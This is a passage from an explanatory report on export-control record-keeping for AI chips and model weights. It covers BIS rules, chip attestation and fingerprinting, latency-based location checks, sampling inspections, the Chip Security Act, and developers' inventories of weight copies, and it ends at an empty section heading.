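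The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Data centres are linked if they share resources and workloads as a single system, even if their only connection is digital. The rule also covers indirect use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a company inside one. The data centre's customer list would include only the first company, so the operator has to ask what the work is for.

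To show that it doesn't know of a prohibited use, the supplier must collect information on how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead, or BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

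It is hard to tell from a company's name who owns it. According to National Law Review, a separate BIS rule, suspended until 10 January 2027, will extend restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties, even if the companies themselves are not on any government list. Once the rule applies, customer records will need to include the owners' names and the size of their stakes.

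The supplier has to keep these customer records and "be able to provide" them. They form a private inventory that BIS can inspect but does not automatically receive, unlike the monthly report.

BIS routinely receives customer information in one case. Suppliers need no licence to provide computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, if they file a report. According to Katten, the report includes the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks performed. The firm also points out that the rule's introduction contradicts this exemption by suggesting that operators serving such systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. It advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before they rely on it.

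### Uses that change after delivery

The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose the Malaysian data centre serves only local banks when the 100 servers arrive, then rents 760 of its 800 chips to Chinese companies a year later. The operator now needs BIS authorisation, even though the servers haven't moved. A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement, so its files should contain a notice as well as an invoice.

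Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to companies in restricted countries have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. The applications could give BIS its first systematic view of the remote rental market, although operators who expect a refusal may end the contracts instead.

BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already covered some of this business. Under its reading, the rule required a licence if a company from a restricted country bought the chips or remotely used more than 50% of the data centre's computing power. In the example, one Chinese company could exceed 50% by renting 401 of the 800 chips, compared with 758 in the new test.

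This reading is contentious. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and repeated this view in 2014. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing that it needed a change in the law.

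The dispute affects what BIS will learn about companies' past conduct. BIS asks companies that broke the older rule to disclose the violation voluntarily, and Katten recommends that they speak to a lawyer first. A company that believes it did nothing unlawful has little reason to send BIS a list of its former Chinese customers.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have recorded

The AI Diffusion Rule (Federal Register, 2025), published in January 2025, would have created a broader set of records. It sorted countries into tiers and extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for certain companies and quantities. One exception allowed each customer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. A seller that relied on it would have needed to know how much the customer had already received that year, including from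 other sellers.

The most extensive counting requirements would have applied to large data centre operators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had already allowed approved data centres abroad to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The Diffusion Rule added conditions for operators approved to build in many countries, including 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building a data centre in a new one.

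Operators from the most trusted countries could also place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside that group. The total included chips belonging to parent companies and subsidiaries. A company with 100,000 H100s could have put up to 25,000 of them outside the group, but it would have had to count all 100,000, including those at home, to know that it was within the limit. The rule now in force doesn't require companies to count chips at home.

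None of this produced a working register. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it, including the country tiers, the 26.9 million TPP exception and the validation scheme for data centres. It also repealed the export control on model weights. BIS kept both an exception for chip manufacturing and its authority over foreign-made products that contain controlled chips.

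However, the unenforced text stayed in the regulations for about eighteen months, and a copy from August 2026 still contains the 60-day notice and the 25% limit. A reader of an older copy could wrongly conclude that BIS was receiving notices of chip movements, when operators did not have to send them. Press reports from March 2026 about a draft chip-export rule could also mislead readers, since a draft creates no duty to report.

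### Malaysia and other governments

Malaysia is one of the few countries with a rule specifically for AI chips. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or to move them through the country. The permits create a record of chips that leave lawfully. In November 2026 the government also announced that data centres must disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use.

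Together, these measures could let officials check Malaysia's chips against records, much as a data centre does with its own stock. Suppose data centres disclose imports of 50,000 H100s, permits cover the export of 4,000, and none have been scrapped. Malaysia should then have 46,000. Running all of them would take about 46 megawatts, so if the data centres' AI halls drew only 20, officials would have a reason to ask where the rest were. There might be an innocent explanation, since servers can wait months for a building to be ready. Power use also can't show which machines are missing, and the comparison works only if the disclosures separate AI servers from ordinary ones.

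Singapore and Taiwan require permits for exports of strategic goods. Like the Malaysian permits, these can record which goods leave the country, but they don't list what each data centre holds.

According to Holland & Knight, US law requires a licence to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, except in transactions that involve only certain preapproved companies. BIS generally expects to approve the licences. Its licence files will contain less information about the preapproved companies, which are presumably the largest buyers.

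The European Union's energy-efficiency law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report on their energy performance. A site with about 500 H100s could be large enough to qualify, but the report is not a list of chips. EUDCA, the European data centre industry's association, notes that member states may add their own data points and require more sites to report. A government could use that freedom to ask about AI chips without setting up a new system.

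Electricity planners in North America need to know how a data centre will behave when the grid is unstable, and AI training can change its power draw abruptly. Uptime Intelligence's *UII Update 511* (2026) reports that, under a technical document called CLE-01, data centres are asked for the quantity or percentage of their computing equipment by type. CLE-01 doesn't define the types. Uptime Intelligence recommends five, including AI training and the use of trained models on graphics processors.

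An answer such as "60% AI training" would help a grid operator more than an investigator, though it would identify a large AI site that had not reported to BIS. The duty to register is also unsettled. Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* describes it as a proposal from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid.

### What the records leave out

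The largest gap in these reporting rules is inside the United States. A sale from one American company to another needs no export licence, customs export filing or monthly report, and the new test for remote access doesn't apply to data centres there. The truck stolen in Oakland was bound for Texas, so its delivery would not have appeared in any export record, and investigators had to rely on the documents of the companies involved.

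In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have covered part of this gap. It would have required American companies to report every quarter, but only on very large training runs and on computing clusters more powerful than about 100,000 H100s. The proposal relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, before BIS finalised the rule.

Resale is another weak point, and how weak depends on the country. In the five countries with the new licence requirement, transferring a server to another company requires a licence or, if the recipient is American, a monthly report. In Japan or Germany, a data centre can generally sell surplus servers to an ordinary local company without telling BIS. Investigators could still get the first buyer's name from the original exporter's file, but they would then have to ask each company in turn who bought the servers next. The search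 could end if any one of those companies had closed or lost its records.

The new reports don't cover chips sold before the rules took effect. Monthly reporting began with transactions in November 2026, four years after Nvidia started shipping the H100. All the chips in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling to China through 2025 had left before then. Older company files may fill in some of the history, but with a five-year retention period, a seller that exported H100s in December 2022 may be free to discard its records at the end of 2027, while the chips are still working and worth stealing.

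Scrapped chips create the opposite error, because they stay in the records after they are destroyed. The November rule's monthly report covers transactions, so it leaves out broken chips that a data centre owns and destroys itself. If the reports to BIS added up to 10,000 chips received by a company, and an inspector counted 9,400, the missing 600 might have been scrapped or smuggled to China. The company could produce disposal certificates that list serial numbers, but BIS would have no serial numbers of its own to check them against.

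## Checking that a recorded chip is where the record says

Checking a chip against its record requires confirming both its identity and its location. An inspector who confirms only the location could be looking at a substitute, and a program that verifies only the chip's identity could still get a correct response after the chip has been moved to another country.

### From a printed number to one physical chip

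The serial number on a label is the easiest identifier to use, because an inspector can read it in a warehouse with the chip switched off and compare it with an invoice. However, a matching number doesn't prove that the chip is the one in the record. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that a smuggler can strip the number from one chip and attach it to another. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Supermicro put serial-number stickers on dummy servers.

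Attestation relies on a unique secret key that the manufacturer stores inside each chip. To check a chip, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key, and the verifier confirms the signature with the matching public key. The random number changes every time, so a forger can't reuse an old answer. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a first screen, then confirming by attestation while the chip is running.

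Attestation ties the record to a key, which someone might copy. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its attestation features to withstand advanced physical attacks. An attacker with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope might be able to extract the key. An ordinary computer in the data centre could then sign on behalf of a chip that had gone to China. The attacker would have to repeat the work for each chip, because every chip has its own key.

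Researchers have therefore looked for an identifier that is harder to copy. Two chips of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is not perfectly uniform. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used small differences in speed between a graphics processor's execution units to tell apart devices with nominally identical hardware. It measured these differences with programs that a website can run.

Tee and Happel applied a related idea to Nvidia's H200. In their test, the chip's processing units race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. A starting number, or seed, determines which threads take part and how long they wait, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The verifier would record many fingerprints before the chip is sold and later ask the chip for one of them that it has never requested.

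They rented 24 H200s through a cloud provider and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval with a lower bound of 98.5%.

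The result is promising but a long way from a working register:

- Picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of hundreds of thousands.
- The program chose the closest match among registered chips. A real check would also have to reject an unregistered substitute, and repeat runs on the same chip occasionally differed widely, which makes a cut-off hard to set.
- Tee and Happel have still to find out whether a fingerprint survives transport, temperature changes and years of use.
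- Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by just 1%, the 29-millisecond difference would be enough for a signal to travel to a chip 2,900 km away and back.

| Identifier | What it ties the record to | Works when the chip is off? | How someone could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | A label | Yes | Move or copy the label |
| Attestation | A secret key | No | Extract the key from the chip |
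| Manufacturing fingerprint | The chip's physical behaviour | No | Simulate the chip fast enough; nobody has yet shown how hard this is |

Recent news reports also use "fingerprint" to mean traces in a model's weights of the chips used to train it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* describes how a group called UnemploymentLabs looked for these traces in published weights. The method can distinguish Nvidia's Blackwell family from the older Hopper family, which includes the H100, because the two families have different numbers of processing units. It can't identify an individual chip or show where the chip was.

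### Measuring distance by signal timing

Once a chip can prove its identity, a verifier can use the time it takes to reply as a limit on how far away it is. A typical check works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
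4. The verifier subtracts the time the chip needs to produce a signature. What remains is the travel time in both directions.
5. The verifier converts the travel time into a distance.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so the formula is:

maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time − signing time) ÷ 2, with times in milliseconds

A round trip of 1 millisecond over cable means the chip is within 100 km of the landmark. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a chain of microwave links could raise that limit to 150 km. In practice, the chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay.

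Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur checks one of the 800 H100s in the Malaysian data centre from the earlier example, and the travel time is 3 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 km of the landmark, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away. A reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. But a circle with a 300 km radius around Kuala Lumpur includes part of Sumatra, so this reply alone doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia. Replies to several landmarks would narrow the area to the overlap of their circles.

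A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested or that the operator delayed the reply on purpose. Signal timing can therefore confirm that a chip is near its recorded site but can't find one that has left. This makes it less helpful than Apple's Find My, which shows a lost phone on a map, though El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the two. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining signal timing with a registry that assigns each chip to a site. Investigators then have an address to visit when a reply is late.

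### How accurate the timing is

Little evidence has been published on how accurate the method is. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s, but they don't give its error in kilometres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the method as highly feasible within two to four years but relatively imprecise. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia has confirmed to Reuters that its own software can show which country a chip is in.

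The most detailed figures come from a simulation in *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes putting a mobile-phone radio inside the chip's package, so that the chip's replies bypass the server's software, which the operator controls. A licensed carrier would own the base station.

The main concern was a relay attack, in which the operator moves the chip to a restricted country but leaves equipment at the approved site. That equipment forwards each challenge to the chip over fibre and sends back the chip's genuine signature, so the move can be detected only from the extra delay.

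Honest replies also vary in speed, so the verifier has to set a deadline that nearly all of them meet. An attacker can hide a relay in the gap between the fastest honest reply and the deadline. Each millisecond of that gap is enough for a round trip over about 100 km of fibre.

| Simulated result | Default 5G | Low-latency 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the fastest honest reply and the deadline | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
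| Relay that the gap could hide, by the formula | About 3,900 km | 260 km |
| Relay length at which every reply was late | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The formula assumes that every relayed reply is as fast as the fastest honest one, so for default 5G it gives a longer distance than the simulated attack achieved.

Even the better version would be less reliable near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip moved from there across the border could still meet the deadline some of the time. The simulation also modeled only one chip using an otherwise idle base station. Chips already in use don't have the radio.

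False alarms are another difficulty. Rajaraman and colleagues set the deadline so that one in 1,000 honest replies is late. If a verifier checked 100,000 chips once a day, about 100 honest chips would fail every day, too many to visit. The researchers therefore flag a chip only when it misses at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks. An honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of missing that many in any 1,000 checks, if its misses are independent. A distant relay that fails every check would be flagged after nine checks.

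Avellar and Grunewald write that an attacker could also shorten the delay with unused fibre and high-speed links, or report false times by taking over a landmark server. They recommend a dense network of landmarks near the countries where diversion is most likely.

### Chips that give no answer

Signal timing works only if the chip has power, the right software and a network connection, and a chip in a crate or warehouse has none of these. Avellar and Grunewald note that timing checks can't start until someone installs the chip in a data centre, so these checks miss diversion during shipping. The B300 servers that a broker counted in Hong Kong warehouses in September 2026 could not have responded to a landmark's signal while switched off.

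A smuggler can also run a chip in its new location and block its connection to the landmarks so that it doesn't respond. The verifier can't tell from the lack of response alone whether the chip is stolen, broken or in a building that has lost power. Some lawful data centres also cut themselves off from outside networks for security.

When a chip doesn't respond, the verifier can check the status field in its record. If the chip is listed as under repair, the verifier can ask for the repair papers, but if it is listed as in use, its failure to respond needs an explanation.

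### Inspecting a sample

An inspector can find chips that are switched off, but checking every chip in a large data centre would take too long. Inspectors can check a random sample instead. If a share *f* of the recorded chips is missing, the chance that any one randomly chosen chip is present is 1 − *f*. The chance that all *n* chips in the sample are present is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

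With 1% of chips missing and a sample of 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share missing | 30 inspected | 100 inspected | 300 inspected | 1,000 inspected | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 2,995 |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the total stock, as long as the stock is much larger than the sample. A sample of about 300 chips would be enough to detect a 1% loss whether the stock is 10,000 chips or a million.

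The formula requires a separate random choice for each chip. Checking whole servers instead takes less time but is less likely to reveal a theft, because smugglers usually take whole servers. Suppose the Malaysian data centre has replaced one of its 100 servers with a dummy, so that 8 of its 800 chips are missing. An inspector who chooses 300 chips at random will have to open about 98 servers to reach them all, and will almost certainly find the dummy. An inspector who checks every chip in 38 servers will look at 304 chips but has only a 38% chance of finding it. Checking one or two chips in every server would work better.

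The same problem arises between companies. If most data centres are honest and a few divert nearly everything they buy, inspectors will learn little from a large sample at an honest one. They also can't sample chips that aren't on the list. Avellar and Grunewald cite nuclear inspections as a warning, because the International Atomic Energy Agency's reliance on checks at known facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1990s.

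If the 300 chips in a sample were at 300 different sites, checking them would take 300 visits, about a sixth of the 1,786 checks that BIS made after shipment in fiscal 2025. If they were all in one data centre, a single visit could cover them, but it would take 25 hours at five minutes per chip. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and working with outdated technology, and think that even the $450 million requested for fiscal 2027 would not fully close the gap. They suggest accrediting private auditors to do some of the work, but no such scheme exists yet.

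Under one inspection plan, the company supplies the export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the receiving records. Inspectors then check the serial numbers, test that the equipment works, and take time- and location-stamped photographs. Data centres aren't generally required to keep a list of serial numbers, though the now-repealed validation scheme did require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports.

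Avellar and Grunewald also describe cheaper ways to see the chips:

- Fixed cameras can watch the racks, with each camera in view of another so that tampering shows up on video.
- An auditor can direct a member of staff with a camera around the building and ask for unexpected actions, such as holding up a code, to make a faked video harder to produce.
- BIS can name a chip by its serial number and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a US embassy or consulate.

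The last method doesn't require inspectors to travel and shouldn't disrupt the data centre much. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre found that staff already replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. However, the deadline has to be shorter than the journey back from wherever the chip might be hidden. A holder in Hong Kong, for instance, could retrieve a chip hidden in Shenzhen before the deadline.

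Even a perfect count also shows only where chips were on the day it took place, not where they went afterwards. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had studied the deployments of Megaspeed, the Singapore company accused of diversion, and "counted every one" of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

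CSET compared signal timing with physical inspection and found timing more cost-effective. It recommends supplementing a timing system with a small number of physical inspections. This seems right, because a verifier can send a signal to every connected chip each day and send inspectors only to those that reply late or not at all.

### What Google and Nvidia already track

Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge of the system, that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips and others in its data centres for security purposes. Google runs both the data centres and the tracking, so it has no reason to falsify the locations, but an export check has to work even when the operator wants it to fail.

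Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence depends on the operator's cooperation. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring the health and inventory of chips. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The tool estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

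Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026 and supports three generations of chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It includes cryptographic attestation only for the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so it provides weaker proof for a record of an H100 than for a record of a B300.

Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that the original version would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. In November 2026, however, Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI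 computing power) outside the United States to use the software.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will also inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery. It hasn't said what will happen to customers who don't comply, and TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

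Rajaraman and colleagues object that the operator can disable or remove software that runs under its control. This is still true now that Nvidia has made the software compulsory, but a missing report is more suspicious than before, when a customer with no data in the system might have chosen not to join.

### The Chip Security Act

US law doesn't yet require anyone to verify a chip's location after export. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where exported chips end up. The Chip Security Act is meant to give BIS a reliable way to find out.

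Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Senate version in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsor the House version. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before they are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The verification had to use "techniques that are feasible and appropriate", according to the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

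The bill doesn't require signal timing. According to Infobae, companies could use inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip. In *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, ASF and GeoComply expect location verification to be the main method, but GeoComply sells location-verification services and would benefit from that outcome.

The bill would also require companies to report diversion. MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips* says exporters would have to tell BIS if their chips have gone somewhere other than the intended destination or if someone has tampered with them. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says chip manufacturers would have to share credible information about potential diversion. Exporters must already investigate warning signs before a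 sale. The bill would also require a company to tell the government about a problem it learned of years later.

Cotton's version also directs the Commerce and Defense departments to study further security mechanisms and review them annually for three years. In return, Commerce would have to recommend ways to make export controls more flexible. Officials might approve more sales if they could confirm where chips were.

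The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, unanimously according to Avellar and Grunewald. By 11 November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it.

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to include the Act in the final defence package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, attributes this to people familiar with the talks. The Act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

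Eastland describes the current version as requiring a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. The "or" may allow Commerce to accept inventory monitoring on its own. An exporter could then comply by collecting lists from its customers, which would leave BIS with the same paperwork problem as before. If Commerce's regulations require serial numbers on those lists and regular physical or cryptographic checks, the Act could produce the first chip-by-chip records of American AI chips abroad.

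### The dispute over tracking

The chip industry's main objection was that tracking might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But according to Infobae, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could comply, although they never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

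Nvidia has also changed its public statements about the scale of the problem. In 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. By October 2026, the company was calling the known diversion insignificant, and at the end of November it made its tracking software compulsory for some customers. That makes it hard to argue that chips can't be tracked at all, but Nvidia has shown only that it can locate chips whose operators cooperate. Critics can still reasonably doubt that the method would catch a skilled smuggler.

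Security is a more difficult question. In 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over concerns that the H20, a chip Nvidia was allowed to sell there, might contain a backdoor (a hidden way into the system). According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied this in a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware". He argued that even a well-intentioned secret backdoor would be a dangerous weakness.

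CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that location software would not be a backdoor because it would be transparent and under the owner's control. It also says the software could not switch off a chip or slow it down. Infobae reports that the Act would reveal where chips are without allowing anyone to disable them.

Customers can trust the software because they can inspect it and turn it off, but supporters tend to overlook that a smuggler can turn it off too. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this problem by sealing the radio and the key inside the chip's package, but that design is much closer to what worries the Chinese government. The compromise is probably to leave the software under the owner's control and treat a long gap in reporting as a reason to visit.

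The effect on privacy depends on what the software sends. A signed reply to a landmark needs to reveal only the chip's identity and an approximate location. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily customers use their chips and how much power and memory bandwidth the chips use. A cloud company might not want its supplier to see how busy its data centres are. A law that aimed only to detect diversion could require the signed reply and leave the rest optional.

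Estimates of the cost of location verification differ, even when they come from the same source. The usual source is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites it for a total of less than $1 million to set up and maintain a system with several dozen landmarks over several years. Avellar and Grunewald cite it for up to $1 million to develop the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even $12.5 million is about the US price of 23 eight-chip B300 servers, so the landmarks themselves are unlikely to be a serious burden on Nvidia.

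Hardware methods would cost more. Mike Borza of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that most real-time tracking relies on radio or network technology that a chip might not otherwise need. Cost estimates for the landmarks leave out the work of investigating failed checks. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that the bill doesn't reflect how companies build, deploy and move chips.

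Foreign governments and customers may object to a system that reports to an American company or agency, even if it is accurate. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve or erode global trust in US technology. Buyers who lose that trust may switch to Chinese chips, which would not appear in an American register. On-site inspections also affect sovereignty, because they bring American officials or their auditors into a foreign data centre, while a timing check can confirm a chip's location from outside the building.

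## How developers keep track of copies of model weights

A developer that wants to know where the copies of a model's weights are has to record each copy when making it and again when deleting it. A verifier can check on a chip by sending it a signal or sending someone to look at it, but neither method works for a copy of the weights, because it is an ordinary file that could be on any machine.

### One model from training to retirement

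According to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, identified at least five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. One model can pass through all of them.

Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters, so each copy takes up about 1 terabyte. The table counts complete sets of weights, on drives or in the memory of running chips. The numbers are invented.

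| Stage | Stored by the developer | Stored by cloud partners | In chips' memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late in training | 40 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| Fine-tuning and testing | 24 | 0 | 10 | 34 |
| Peak use | 14 | 12 | 600 | 626 |
| Retirement | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

During training, groups of chips work on different parts of the data and combine their results after every step. Each group has its own set of weights, which accounts for the 16 sets in memory. The developer has also saved 20 checkpoints, with a backup of each, in case a fault stops the run. A single set of weights may be spread across dozens of chips, so a list of devices has to show which pieces make up a whole copy.

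After training, staff delete most of the checkpoints and make new versions of the model. A fine-tuned version has had extra training for a particular purpose. A compressed version stores each weight in fewer bits, so it can run on fewer chips. Developers often train several versions in parallel to compare settings, according to *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. In the example, the developer stores 24 copies: five checkpoints, a backup of each, 12 fine-tuned candidates and two compressed versions. Another ten copies are running on test servers.

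Outside testers don't necessarily add to the number of copies. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes test results and access keys for unreleased models in its list of the sensitive material it holds, but not weights. A key lets METR send questions to a model that stays on the developer's machines, so the developer has to add METR to its list of people with access but not to its list of copies. A tester who needs to run the model on their own machines would appear on both lists.

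The number of copies rises most when the model goes on sale, because each server or group of servers that answers customers has to load its own copy of the weights. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says the company offers its main Claude models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that it offers a national-security version in two classified Amazon clouds. In the example, three cloud partners each store the weights in four regions, which makes 12 copies on drives that the developer doesn't own.

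When the developer retires the model, it shuts down the servers, which clears their memory, and asks the partners to delete their files. It keeps one archived copy and a backup. The total falls from 626 to 2 only if every deletion worked and nobody made an unlisted copy. An engineer might have copied a checkpoint for an experiment and forgotten about it, or a backup system might have saved a file automatically. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's brain* says one category in RAND's list of ways to steal weights covers extra copies that are vulnerable because nobody monitors them properly.

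Copies of model weights held by people outside the developer have leaked before. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The sources it cites are about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, while Mistral's chief executive blamed the leak of its model on an employee of a customer with early access.

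### What a file hash can match

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file's contents. A common method, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, whether the file is a photograph or a terabyte of weights. Identical files have the same hash, and finding two different files that share one is practically impossible.

A developer can use hashes to check its list of copies. If the record for a server in Ohio gives the hash of the approved version, a program can hash the file on that server and compare the two. If they differ, the file is damaged, altered or the wrong version. In its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where digital content comes from, recommends the same check to show that nobody has tampered with a training dataset.

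Hashes are much less useful for recognising a stolen copy. A change to a single bit in the file gives a completely different hash, even though the model would behave almost exactly as before. A thief doesn't need to be trying to hide anything, because ordinary steps change the hash too:

- Converting the file to another format rearranges the data.
- Fine-tuning changes many of the weights slightly.
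- Compression rounds the weights, so 0.1234 and 0.1187 might both become 0.12.

Hashing the file in a thousand pieces would help identify a copy if the thief had changed only a few of them, since the others would still match. Compression changes nearly every piece, so this method would not help identify a compressed copy.

A matching hash is strong evidence that a file is a copy, but a mismatch provides little evidence about where the file came from. A developer also needs a separate hash for every checkpoint and version, because the thief may have taken one that never went on sale.

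### Keys, access lists and records of deletion

A developer can control and count the keys that make copies of its model weights readable, even though it can't count copies it doesn't know about. It encrypts each stored file and keeps the key on a separate system. Whenever a server starts the model, it requests the key from that system, which checks that the server is on the approved list and records the request.

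This gives the developer another balance to check:

unexplained key releases = keys released − approved uses

If the key system released keys 640 times in a day and staff can match 638 of those releases to approved uses, the other two need an explanation. This check works even if a thief has an encrypted copy of the weights, because the thief still needs the key to read it. It fails if the thief also takes the key, or copies the weights from a server's memory after the server has decrypted them.

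Confidential computing reduces that second risk. The processor decrypts the data only inside a protected area that other software on the machine can't read. SecurityWeek reports that RAND wanted this protection to be standard for weights. An authorised program inside the protected area still has to use the weights, so staff must check what it can send out.

An access list names the people and programs that may use the weights. It goes out of date when someone changes jobs or a team stops using a program. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* calls for checks at least every six months, so an engineer who moved to another team just after a check in January could keep their access until July. The code also calls for limits on how many people can reach the weights without going through a restricted interface, and for alerts when weights are copied to devices the developer doesn't manage.

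Each deletion needs its own record listing the copy, the date, the method and the person or program that confirmed it. One method is to destroy the encryption key, which makes every file encrypted with that key unreadable, including forgotten backups. This works only if nobody has copied the key or a decrypted version of the file. If all 12 cloud copies share one key, the developer can't delete the copy in one region this way without making the other 11 unreadable. Using separate keys avoids this but gives the developer more keys to protect. Neither arrangement solves the problem Barnett raised of proving that every copy is gone.

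### How heavy use can hide a loss

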